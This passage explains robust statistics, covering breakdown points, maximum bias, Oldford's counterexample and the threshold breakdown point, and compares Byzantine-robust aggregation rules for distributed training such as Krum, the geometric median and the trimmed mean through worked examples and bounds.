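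Rousseeuw also compared the methods on artificial data in which 40 percent of the points were bad. Thirty good points followed a line with slope 1 and intercept 2, with x-values between 1 and 4. Twenty bad points formed a cluster around $x=7$, $y=2$. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and three existing robust methods gave almost the same line. Least median of squares gave 0.97. The repeated median gave 0.30, less than a third of the true slope. When the cluster moved further down, the repeated median line shifted a little more towards it and then stopped, so by definition the estimator had not broken down.

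## How wrong can an estimate be before it breaks down?

The breakdown point is the share of bad data at which the error becomes unbounded. Below that share, the error is bounded but can still be large enough to make the estimate useless, as happened with the repeated median's slope in Rousseeuw's artificial data.

### The maximum bias of the median

The maximum bias of an estimator is the largest error that a given share of corrupted data can force on it. Statisticians usually calculate it for very large samples, where random variation no longer matters, and under Peter Huber's contamination model. In this model a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data comes from the expected distribution $F_0$ and the rest from any distribution $H$ that the adversary likes:

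$$F=(1-\varepsilon)F_0+\varepsilon H.$$

Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, derives the maximum bias of the median when $F_0$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary does the most harm by putting all the bad data on one side, say far to the right. Only good data then lie to the left of the median $b$, and they must make up half of the total. With $\Phi(b)$ for the share of a Gaussian distribution below $b$,

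$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(b)=\tfrac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

If 20 percent of the data are bad, for example, 62.5 percent of the good data lie below the median of all the data, because 0.5/0.8 is 0.625. The median is then 0.32 standard deviations above the true centre.

The table gives the maximum bias for several shares of bad data, in standard deviations of the good data. For comparison, it includes a mean with 20 percent trimming at each end and a straight-line approximation for the median.

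| Bad data | Median | Straight-line approximation | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.38 | unbounded |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 | unbounded |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 | unbounded |

The median's error grows slowly at first and then ever faster as the share of bad data rises. The trimmed mean fails more abruptly. Its maximum bias is only 0.42 when 20 percent of the data are bad, but infinite for any larger share.

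The straight line comes from the influence function. For the median of Gaussian data, this function has a maximum of 1.25, so each additional percent of bad data should add about 0.0125 standard deviations of error. Loh's notes repeat a rule of thumb from a 1986 textbook by Hampel and three colleagues that this extrapolation is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, these limits are 12.5 and 25 percent bad data. At 12.5 percent, the line gives 0.16 and the true value is 0.18. At 25 percent, it gives 0.31 and the true value is 0.43, so the line is less accurate there than "usable" suggests.

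More data do not reduce this error. With 100 Gaussian observations, the random error of the median is about 0.125 standard deviations, close to the maximum bias of 0.14 that 10 percent bad data can cause. With 10,000 observations, the random error falls to 0.0125, but the maximum bias is still 0.14. Similarly, if a server takes the median of its workers' updates, adding workers does not help if the corrupted share stays the same. An update also has many entries, and an error of this size in each adds up to a large error in the whole vector.

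#### Why no other rule does better

Huber proved in 1964 that no translation equivariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median in this setting. His proof is a finite version of the two-camps argument, which shows that the breakdown point cannot exceed one half.

When the Gaussian curve is scaled down by $1-\varepsilon$, the part to the left of $b$ has an area of one half. Joining that part to its mirror image around $b$ therefore gives a proper distribution centred at $b$. Its curve never falls below the scaled Gaussian curve, so it is a Gaussian distribution with a share $\varepsilon$ of contamination. Its reflection around zero is centred at $-b$ and is also a contaminated version of the same Gaussian.

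The two distributions are identical except for a shift of $2b$, so an equivariant estimator must give results that are $2b$ apart, although the true centre is zero in both cases. At least one result is therefore wrong by $b$ or more, and $b$ is the median's maximum bias.

The median sacrifices some precision for this protection. Martin and Zamar (1991), in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location*, point out that its efficiency of 63.7 percent on Gaussian data may be too low for some applications.

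### The maximum bias of a slope

A similar calculation works for the Theil-Sen estimator. Suppose that the x-values and the errors are Gaussian, and measure slopes in units of the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the x-values. The error in the slope between two good points then follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. A share $\tfrac12+\arctan(b)/\pi$ of it lies below $b$. The adversary places the bad points so that every slope involving one of them is huge and positive. Clean pairs make up $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ of all pairs, so

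$$(1-\varepsilon)^2\left(\frac12+\frac{\arctan b}{\pi}\right)=\frac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b=\tan\!\left[\frac{\pi}{2}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)\right].$$

The maximum bias is 0.39 with 10 percent bad points, 1.22 with 20 percent, 2.75 with 25 percent and 39 with 29 percent. In practice, the estimator has failed by 25 percent, where it can be wrong by 2.75 units, well before its breakdown point of 29.3 percent.

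The repeated median has no equally simple formula for its maximum bias, because bad points affect both of its medians. At a good point in the centre of the data, they shift the first median by $\tan\left[\pi\varepsilon/(2(1-\varepsilon))\right]$, and they then push the second median further. The maximum bias is therefore at least 0.18 with 10 percent bad points, 0.41 with 20 percent, 0.80 with 30 percent and 1.73 with 40 percent. Solving the full equation numerically for 10 percent gives about 0.2, roughly half the value for Theil-Sen. Adrover and Zamar (2004) studied the maximum bias of both estimators in detail in *Bias robustness of three median-based regression estimates*.

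When the share of bad points is very small, the comparison between Theil-Sen and the repeated median depends on gross-error sensitivity, the greatest height of the influence function. Hössjer and colleagues report that Theil-Sen has the higher sensitivity. In the Gaussian case, their formula gives $\pi/2$ for the repeated median, and the corresponding calculation gives $\pi$ for Theil-Sen. One percent of bad points can therefore shift the repeated median by about 0.016 and Theil-Sen by about 0.031.

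This changes the choice between the two estimators when the bad points are deliberate. Theil-Sen varies less from sample to sample, but bad points bias it more. In a sample of 100 points, roughly three or four bad points in the worst positions are enough to give it the larger mean squared error. When outliers are rare, the choice hardly matters. Raymaekers (2023), in *robslopes*, fitted flight time against distance for 327,346 flights from New York and got nearly identical slopes from both.

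### Oldford's counterexample

Since the definition of breakdown asks only whether the error is finite, an estimator can meet it without being robust in any useful sense. Oldford (1983), in *A Note on High Breakdown Regression Estimators*, constructed one in the same year that Donoho and Huber published their definition. It has three steps:

1. Find the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of the y-values.
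2. Discard every point whose y-value is more than $c$ MADs from the median, where $c$ is a constant of at least 1.
3. Fit the remaining points by least squares.

When $c$ is very large, the second step discards nothing from ordinary data, so the estimator gives the same result as least squares. The estimator's breakdown point still approaches 50 percent as the sample grows.

The proof shows that as long as fewer than half of the points are bad, the median and the MAD of the y-values stay bounded, and so does every y-value that survives the second step. The slope could then be infinite only if the surviving points had almost no spread in x. Enough good points survive to rule this out, since adding bad points cannot reduce the spread that the good ones already provide.

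It remains to count the good survivors. At least half of all points lie within one MAD of the median, so at least $n-\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ points survive, of which at most $m$ are bad. If the model has $p$ parameters and the x-values are not in some degenerate position, more than $p$ good survivors are enough. The breakdown point is therefore at least

$$\frac{n-\lfloor n/2\rfloor-p}{n},$$

or 48 percent for a line with an intercept and 100 points.

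The six points near $y=2x$ from the earlier example show how large an error this guarantee allows. Their y-values have a median of 7.0 and a MAD of 3.1, so with $c=1{,}000$ the estimator keeps every point whose y-value is within 3,100 of 7. If an adversary changes the last y-value from 12 to a million, the estimator discards the point and returns a slope of 1.99, but if the adversary changes it to 3,000, the estimator keeps the point and returns a slope of 429. Moving the last point to $x=1{,}000$, $y=7$ lowers the slope to 0.001, because the rule ignores x-values and so keeps the point. A single bad point causes each of these last two errors, but both are finite, so neither counts as breakdown.

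Oldford traced the flaw to the requirement that the supremum in the definition be infinite. Most estimators give an infinite slope only when some y-value goes to infinity, so an estimator can satisfy the definition just by removing extreme y-values. The counterexample even appears better than the repeated median or least median of squares, because it is trivial to compute, highly efficient on Gaussian data, and independent of how the explanatory variables are expressed. Oldford also showed a data set in which a single point essentially determines the least median of squares line, so the problem is not confined to artificial estimators.

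### Exact fit

Donoho and Rousseeuw suggested the exact fit property to Oldford as one repair. When all the good points lie exactly on a line, the exact fit value is the largest share of points that an adversary can replace in any way without changing the estimate at all. Siegel proved that this share approaches one half for the repeated median, and Rousseeuw proved the same for least median of squares.

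Suppose the six points lie exactly on $y=2x$ and an adversary raises the last y-value from 12 to 30. Ten of the 15 slopes are still 2, so Theil-Sen returns 2. The repeated median also returns 2. Oldford's estimator keeps the false point and returns 4.57. Its exact fit value is zero because one bad point of moderate size always changes a least squares line.

The exact fit property separates estimators that can ignore a minority of bad points from those that only limit the damage. But real measurements never lie exactly on a line. Although least median of squares has the best possible exact fit value, a single point could still determine its line in Oldford's data.

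### M-estimators and the threshold breakdown point

Another repair is to replace the infinite error in the definition with a finite one. Oldford considered this in 1983 and had two objections. The breakdown point would depend on the chosen limit and would be harder to work out. It would also depend on how one expresses the coefficients, since changing the units changes the numerical size of an error.

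Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, take up the idea and largely remove the first difficulty for a common class of estimators. Their threshold breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to move the estimate by at least a chosen amount $\eta$. For a sample $x$ of $n$ values and an estimate $\hat\theta(x)$,

$$\mathrm{BP}_\eta=\frac1n\min\big\{m:\ |\hat\theta(y)-\hat\theta(x)|\ge\eta\ \text{ for some } y \text{ that differs from } x \text{ in at most } m \text{ places}\big\}.$$

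As $\eta$ goes to infinity, the threshold breakdown point becomes Donoho and Huber's breakdown point. Its inverse, the m-sensitivity, measures how far $m$ replacements can move the estimate. It is the largest $\eta$ for which the threshold breakdown point is at most $m/n$. Researchers in differential privacy had already used essentially the same quantity. They add noise to published statistics to protect individuals, and they need to know how far a few people's data can move a result.

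#### The formula for M-estimators

An M-estimator chooses the value $\theta$ that minimises a total loss $\sum\rho(x_i-\theta)$. Squaring the distances gives the mean, and taking their absolute values gives the median. If $\psi$ is the derivative of $\rho$, the estimate solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(x_i-\theta)=0,$$

so $\psi$ describes how strongly each value pulls on the estimate. For the mean, the pull grows in proportion to the distance. For the median, $\psi$ is $+1$ for every value above the estimate and $-1$ for every value below it. Huber's estimator lies between the two: the pull grows with distance up to a cutoff $k$ and then stays constant.

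Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that the breakdown point is one half whenever $\rho$ is symmetric and $\psi$ is bounded and never decreases. Huber's estimator therefore has a breakdown point of 50 percent with any cutoff $k$. But 10 percent bad data can shift it by only 0.18 standard deviations with the usual cutoff of 1.345, and by 111 standard deviations with a cutoff of 1,000, which makes it practically the mean. Both versions are translation equivariant, so requiring equivariance does not remove the flaw that Oldford found.

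The threshold breakdown point does distinguish them. To raise an M-estimate as far as possible, an adversary removes the $m$ smallest values and puts $m$ infinitely large ones in their place. The estimate reaches the target $\hat\theta+\eta$ if the upward pull at the target is at least as strong as the downward pull:

$$\sum_{i>m}\psi\big(x_{(i)}-(\hat\theta+\eta)\big)+m\,\psi(\infty)\ \ge\ 0.$$

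Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value and $\psi(\infty)$ is the pull of an infinitely distant value. A mirrored condition applies to lowering the estimate. The threshold breakdown point is the smallest $m$ that satisfies either condition, divided by $n$. For the mean, $\psi(\infty)$ is infinite, so $m=1$ is enough to reach any target.

#### The median of nine measurements

For the median, the formula reduces to counting. Let $a$ be the number of original values at or above the target. After $m$ replacements, $a+m$ values pull upwards and $n-a-m$ pull downwards, so the adversary needs

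$$m\ge \frac n2-a.$$

The nine length measurements 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.2 and 10.3 centimetres have a median of 10.0. To raise the median by 0.2, an adversary must make at least five of the values 10.2 or higher. Three already are, so the adversary must replace two others. Lowering the median by 0.2 would take four replacements. The threshold breakdown point for 0.2 centimetres is therefore 2/9, or 22 percent.

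| Values replaced | Largest rise | Largest fall | m-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

The classical breakdown point of this median is 5/9. That figure does not describe the first four rows, which matter most to someone who needs the length to within a tenth of a centimetre.

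#### Choosing which values to replace

Ke and Avella Medina prove that the m-sensitivity approaches a maximum bias curve as the sample grows. This curve is higher than the one in Huber's contamination model because the adversary can choose which good values to remove. For example, replacing the lowest 10 percent of a large sample with very high values moves the median to the original 60th percentile. For standard Gaussian data, replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ in this way moves the median to $\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$.

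| Share replaced | Good values removed at random | Lowest good values removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

An attacker who can choose which values to replace must therefore replace 19 percent of the data to move the median by half a standard deviation, and 34 percent to move it by a whole one. In distributed training, the second column applies to an attacker who takes over workers without knowing what they would have sent, and the third to one who sees the updates before choosing which workers to take over.

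In Ke and Avella Medina's simulations, the sensitivity of M-estimators rose earlier and more steeply for Cauchy data than for Gaussian data. Increasing the sample size from 500 to 2,000 observations made almost no difference when the replaced share stayed the same.

#### When one observation changes the conclusion

The same method can measure how easily bad data overturn the result of a statistical test. Ke and Avella Medina applied it to a trial of calcium and blood pressure in 21 men, of whom ten took calcium and eleven a placebo. With robust estimates of the two group averages, the original data showed no significant effect. With Huber's estimator, replacing a single observation could make the effect significant at the usual 5 percent level. At the stricter 0.1 percent level, a single replacement could not change the result. The estimates themselves break down only when the data for five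 men, half of the smaller group, are bad.

The exact formula applies only to estimating a single number whose scale is known. If the estimator must also estimate the spread from the same data, an adversary can distort both at once, and Ke and Avella Medina give only upper and lower bounds for that case. Oldford's second objection also remains, because someone has to choose $\eta$ and its units.

### Is a high breakdown point worth having?

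Huber helped define the finite-sample breakdown point but later thought some statisticians valued it too highly. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, calls uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50 percent "just as foolish" as uncritical use of a method whose breakdown point is below 5 percent. He blames the exaggerated importance of high-breakdown regression partly on Tukey's emphasis on very heavy-tailed data and partly on his own paper with Donoho.

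The maximum bias supports his warning. Tolerating 49 percent bad data instead of 40 is of little use if the error at 40 percent is already a whole standard deviation. Someone who expects 5 percent bad data should compare estimators by their error at 5 percent and by their efficiency. Choosing the one with the highest breakdown point could make the estimate much less precise in exchange for protection that is never needed.

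The classical breakdown point is still useful in practice because it needs no model of the good data or the attacker and is often easy to compute. The median of nine numbers tolerates four arbitrary replacements whatever the numbers are, whereas the values in the tables above hold only for Gaussian data. For Theil-Sen, counting clean pairs is enough to find the breakdown point. Oldford, despite his criticism, noted that for estimators such as least median of squares, the breakdown point is often easier to work out than the response to a single bad value.

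These advantages apply to the version that counts replaced values. When a definition uses a distance between distributions, the breakdown point can depend on which distance is chosen. Davies and Gather give the example of the MAD, whose breakdown point is 1/4 if the distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and 1/2 if it is the largest difference in the probability of any interval.

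The operator of a server that combines updates from workers often knows in advance only how many bad updates the estimator can tolerate, not the distribution of the honest updates or the attacker's plan. Staying below the breakdown point is necessary but not sufficient, because training can still fail after many small errors, each well within the bounds.

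## How many corrupted workers can an aggregation rule for vectors tolerate?

According to *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025), an update for a modern neural network is a vector that typically has more than $2^{30}$ entries, or about a billion. A server can find the median of a list of numbers by sorting them, but vectors have no natural order, so researchers have devised several substitutes for the median. Most of them tolerate nearly half of the workers being corrupted. They differ far more in how much error an attacker can cause below that limit.

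### Six rules and seven updates

Suppose seven workers each send an update with two entries. Five are honest and send (1.0, 2.0), (1.4, 1.7), (0.7, 2.2), (1.1, 2.3) and (0.8, 1.8). The other two send corrupted updates. The server's task is to estimate the mean of the five honest updates, which is (1.0, 2.0), without any information about which two are corrupted.

The simplest rule is the plain average. Giving workers different weights does not make it safer. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one corrupted worker controls any weighted sum in which its own weight is not zero. If the weights are $\lambda_i$ and the attacker wants the result $U$, worker $n$ sends

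$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i<n}\lambda_iV_i\Big).$$

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of all the first entries, then of all the second entries, and so on. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ smallest and $f$ largest values of each entry and averages the other $n-2f$. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) brought both rules into distributed training. Any corrupted value that survives the trimming lies within the range of the honest values for that entry. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives the proof. A corrupted value above every honest one must be among the $f$ largest, so the rule removes it, and the same holds at the lower end.

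An aggregation rule that treats each coordinate separately can produce a vector unlike any that a worker sent. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), although the coordinates of each worker's vector add up to 1.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole vector and picks the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. In both cases, every update pulls on the point equally hard, however far away it is, so an honest majority can keep corrupted updates from moving the point arbitrarily far.

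Krum selects one of the updates. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two corrupted workers can together defeat an obvious selection rule, which is to pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose eight honest workers send values very close to 0, one corrupted worker sends 900 and another sends 100. The average of all ten is 100, and the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks the second attacker's value.

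Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, avoids this by ignoring distant updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others, and it returns the update with the lowest total. With ten workers and $f=2$, it counts six neighbours, so the value 100 scores about 60,000 and the honest values score close to zero.

MultiKrum computes the same scores and averages the $m$ lowest-scoring updates, where the server chooses $m$. Setting $m=1$ gives Krum, and a common choice is $m=n-f$, the number of honest workers.

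The table shows what each rule returns for two attacks on the seven workers. In the first, both corrupted workers send (10, −10), and in the second both send (1.3, 1.6). The error is the distance from the honest mean.

| Rule | Remote attack | Error | Nearby attack | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (3.57, −1.43) | 4.29 | (1.09, 1.89) | 0.14 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.10, 1.80) | 0.22 | (1.10, 1.80) | 0.22 |
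| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | (1.17, 1.83) | 0.24 | (1.13, 1.83) | 0.21 |
| Geometric median | (1.05, 1.91) | 0.11 | (1.05, 1.91) | 0.11 |
| Krum | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.00 | (1.30, 1.60) | 0.50 |
| MultiKrum, $m=5$ | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.00 | (1.14, 1.82) | 0.23 |

Krum performs perfectly against the remote attack but worst of the six rules against the nearby one. In the nearby attack, the attackers' two updates are identical, so each has a neighbour at distance zero. Each scores 0.27, lower than the best honest update's 0.29, so Krum returns the attackers' vector. MultiKrum averages that vector with three honest updates, which more than halves the error.

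### The largest number each rule allows

No rule that shifts with its inputs can tolerate corruption of half the workers, whether the inputs are vectors or single numbers. The next table shows the largest $f$ for which each rule has a guarantee and whether the server must supply a value for $f$.

| Rule | Largest $f$ | Of 10 workers | Of 100 workers | Server must supply $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
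| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Coordinate-wise median | $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$ | 4 | 49 | no |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | number trimmed at each end, at most $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$ | 4 | 49 | yes |
| Geometric median | $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$ | 4 | 49 | no |
| Krum, 2017 version | $\lfloor (n-3)/2\rfloor$ | 3 | 48 | yes |
| Krum, with one more neighbour | $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$ | 4 | 49 | yes |
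| MultiKrum, with one more neighbour, $m\le n-f$ | $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$ | 4 | 49 | yes |

Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for $n>2f+2$ and left open whether a weaker condition would suffice. For breakdown, counting neighbours settles the question. Suppose all $f$ corrupted workers send the same remote vector. Each copy has $f-1$ neighbours at distance zero, and the rule counts $n-f-2$ neighbours. If $f-1\ge n-f-2$, or equivalently $n\le 2f+1$, the copies score zero and the rule selects one of them. With a larger $n$, the neighbours counted for any corrupted update include at least one honest update, so a remote corrupted update has a very large score. The 2017 version therefore tolerates four corrupted workers out of ten, one more than its guarantee covers, but only three out of nine.

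Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, include one more neighbour in Krum's score for each update. Krum can then select an update from a remote corrupted cluster only if $n\le 2f$, so it tolerates as many corrupted workers as the median does.

Blanchard and colleagues also proposed a version of MultiKrum that runs Krum $m$ times, removing the selected update after each run. Their proof requires $n-m>2f+2$, so with 100 workers and $f=10$ it covers averaging at most 77 updates. They could not prove that selecting all $m$ updates from a single set of scores is safe, but that is the version people came to use, with slightly different choices of $m$. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), for example, sets $m=n-f-2$.

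### What dimension does to the error

When 10 percent of the data are bad, the median of a single Gaussian quantity can be off by 0.14 standard deviations. A coordinate-wise median can have this error in every entry at once, because a corrupted worker can send a vector whose entries are all very large. By Pythagoras, an error of 0.14 in each of $d$ entries gives a total distance of $0.14\sqrt d$.

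| Entries in the update | Error of the whole vector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 14 |
| 1 million | 140 |
| 1 billion | 4,400 |

The breakdown point is one half in every row. Random error also grows with $\sqrt d$. The mean of 90 honest updates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every entry, is typically $0.105\sqrt d$ from the true gradient, not much less than the attacker's $0.14\sqrt d$. But with fresh data, the noise changes direction each round and largely cancels over a long training run, whereas an attacker can push in the same direction every time.

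The original guarantee for Krum contains the same factor. It requires the true gradient $g$ to satisfy $\|g\|>\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one worker's noise in each entry and $\eta$ depends on $n$ and $f$. For 100 workers and $f=10$, $\eta$ is 20.8, so a typical entry of the gradient must be more than 20 times as large as its noise. A worker can reduce the noise by averaging over more training examples, but if signal and noise are equal at first, it needs about 430 times as many. Gradients also shrink as training approaches a good model, so the condition eventually fails, and the proof then no longer rules out attackers biasing the updates.

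#### Why large vectors hide an attack

In high dimensions, even honest updates are far from their mean. If each update has 10,000 entries with standard deviation 1, a typical honest update is about 100 away from the mean. If a tenth of the workers all send the same vector, also 100 away from the mean, no check on distance from the mean will catch them, but they will move the average by 10.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found an efficient way to detect such an attack. A small group of corrupted vectors can move the average far only if they lie far out in a common direction, which inflates the variance in that direction. In the example it rises from 1 to about 900. Their filter finds the direction with the largest variance, removes points that lie too far out along it, and repeats until no direction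 stands out. The remaining error does not grow with $d$. However, for Gaussian data with unknown mean and covariance, their theorem requires roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is about 100 million for vectors with a thousand entries and 10 percent bad data.

Other rules of this kind need no such sample. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) examines every group of $n-f$ updates and averages the group with the smallest maximum variance across all directions. For 100 workers and $f=10$, there are 17 trillion such groups. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) instead finds the direction in which the updates vary most and lowers each update's weight in proportion to its contribution to that variance. This filter works for any $f<n/2$ and doesn't require knowing how widely honest updates vary.

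Lee and colleagues call an aggregator weak if its error bound grows with $\sqrt d$ and strong if it does not. Both medians and the trimmed mean are weak. Earlier strong rules take time proportional to at least $d^2$, which is too slow for a billion entries. Their filter, RandEigen, takes time roughly proportional to $nd$, and with more than 8,000 entries it ran over 300 times faster than earlier filters. Its proof assumes that less than one twelfth of the updates, or 8.3 percent, are corrupted, though the filter also worked in experiments with 20 percent. A server operator who compared only the proven limits would choose the coordinate-wise median, whose limit is 50 percent, and could get a much larger error.

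Strong rules have a smaller advantage when there are few workers. Their bounds are multiples of the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any direction. Ninety updates vary in at most 89 directions. If the noise in the $d$ entries is independent with variance 1, the total variance is about $d$, so at least one direction has a variance of $d/89$ or more. For a billion entries, this is a standard deviation of at least 3,350, so the bounds still grow with the dimension.

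### The halfspace median

The breakdown point of some estimators does fall as the dimension rises. One example is the halfspace median, which John Tukey proposed. It is the point with the greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest number of data points on one side of any plane through it, counting those on the plane. For single numbers it is the ordinary median. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, it does not depend on the choice of axes.

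Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, proved that the breakdown point of the deepest location in $d$ dimensions is at least $1/(d+1)$ and can reach $1/3$ if the good data are symmetric. Both values follow from counting points. For the first, some location always has a depth of at least $N/(d+1)$ among any $N$ points. If $m$ of the points are bad, a plane can separate a very remote location from all the good points, so the depth there is at most $m$. The deepest location therefore cannot be remote as long as $m<N/(d+1)$.

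If the good data are symmetric, every plane through their centre has at least half of the good points on each side. The centre therefore has a depth of at least $(N-m)/2$, and a remote location can match it only if $m\ge(N-m)/2$, that is, if at least a third of all points are bad. *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) gives a lower bound on this share for other data, $\lambda^*/(1+\lambda^*)$, where $\lambda^*$ is the greatest depth in the good data divided by the number of good points. For symmetric data, $\lambda^*$ is one half, so the bound is also one third.

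The general guarantee is a breakdown point of 33 percent for vectors with two entries, 10 percent for nine and one in a billion for a billion. With a hundred workers, the last of these doesn't cover even one corrupted worker. *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) shows that, even with symmetry, the breakdown point can be far below one third when the number of dimensions is large relative to the number of points.

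Yet Lee and colleagues class the halfspace median as a strong aggregator, because its error below breakdown does not grow with dimension. The coordinate-wise median has a higher breakdown point but a larger error. Nobody uses the halfspace median for training, because computing it is NP-hard and in practice takes prohibitively long as the dimension rises.

### The robustness coefficient

To compare rules below their breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues introduced the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. Let $F$ be the rule, and let $S$ be any group of $n-f$ workers. Write $a_S$ for the mean of the group's updates and $V_S$ for their variance, which is the average squared distance of those updates from $a_S$. The rule has coefficient $\kappa$ if, for all possible updates and every such group,

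$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-a_S\|^2\le \kappa\,V_S.$$

The left side is the squared error if the group $S$ is the honest one. The inequality must hold for every group because the server cannot identify the honest one. Dividing the squared error by the variance makes sense because corrupted updates are harder to detect when the honest ones differ widely.

#### A limit for every rule

Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. For example, ten workers, two of them corrupted, each send a single number as their update. Eight send 0 and two send 1. If the eight zeros are the honest values, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0 to satisfy the inequality.

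But the honest group may consist of the two ones and six of the zeros, while the attackers sent the other two zeros. The honest mean is then 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The rule still returns 0, because its input is the same ten numbers. Its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance, so $\kappa$ is at least $1/3$.

For general $n$ and $f$, the honest mean in this second case is $f/(n-f)$ and the variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives

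$$\kappa\ge\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

If $f$ is at least $n/2$, one group of $n-f$ workers could all send 0 while another group of $n-f$ all send 1. The rule would have to return both values, so no finite $\kappa$ exists.

| Corrupted share | Lower bound on $\kappa$ | Unavoidable error, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.41 |
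| 49% | 24.5 | 4.95 |

The last column is the square root of the bound. The guarantee weakens steadily long before it disappears. When a third of the workers are corrupted, the bound reaches 1, and the unavoidable error is as large as the typical distance between an honest update and the honest mean. Experimenters often work in this range. For example, *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists bounds of 0.33, 0.75 and 2 for its tests.

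The definition of the coefficient $\kappa$ obscures the effect of dimension, as Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) point out in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*. If each of the $d$ entries of the honest updates has variance 1, their total variance is $d$, and a coefficient of 0.125 allows an error of $0.35\sqrt d$. A rule can have a nearly optimal $\kappa$ and still be weak in the sense of Lee and colleagues.

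#### How close the rules come

For the geometric median, an upper bound follows from its definition. Let $r$ be its distance from the honest mean, and let $D$ be the sum of the honest updates' distances from that mean. At the geometric median, the total distance to the honest updates is at least $(n-f)r-D$, whereas at the honest mean it is $D$. Moving from the mean to the geometric median can shorten the total distance to the corrupted updates by at most $fr$. Since the geometric median has the smallest total distance overall,

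$$(n-f)r-D-fr\le D\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r\le\frac{2D}{n-2f}.$$

With 10 percent corrupted workers, $r$ is at most 2.25 times the average distance of an honest update from the honest mean. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) states the result in this form. Allouah and colleagues square this bound to get $\kappa\le4\big((n-f)/(n-2f)\big)^2$. The coordinate-wise median has the same bound because it is a geometric median in each entry.

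These bounds stay at 4 or above even when the corrupted share is tiny, while the lower limit falls towards zero. Part of this gap comes from the rules themselves. Suppose that five honest workers send −1, five send 1, and a single corrupted worker also sends 1. Both medians and Krum return 1, although the honest mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Their coefficients are therefore at least 1, whereas the general lower limit for one corrupted worker in eleven is 0.11. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and returns 0.11, which is close to the honest mean of 0.

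Allouah and colleagues propose a remedy, nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, before the server applies another rule. If that rule has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$. For Krum with one corrupted worker in a hundred, mixing lowers the bound from 6.1 to 0.57. With ten in a hundred, the bound rises from 6.75 to 6.9, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement at that share.

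### New bounds for Krum and MultiKrum

Allouah and colleagues call a rule robust with coefficient $\kappa$ whenever the inequality holds, so any larger coefficient also qualifies. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines $\kappa^*$ as the smallest such coefficient. Every proven coefficient is therefore an upper bound on $\kappa^*$, and every example where the rule performs badly gives a lower bound.

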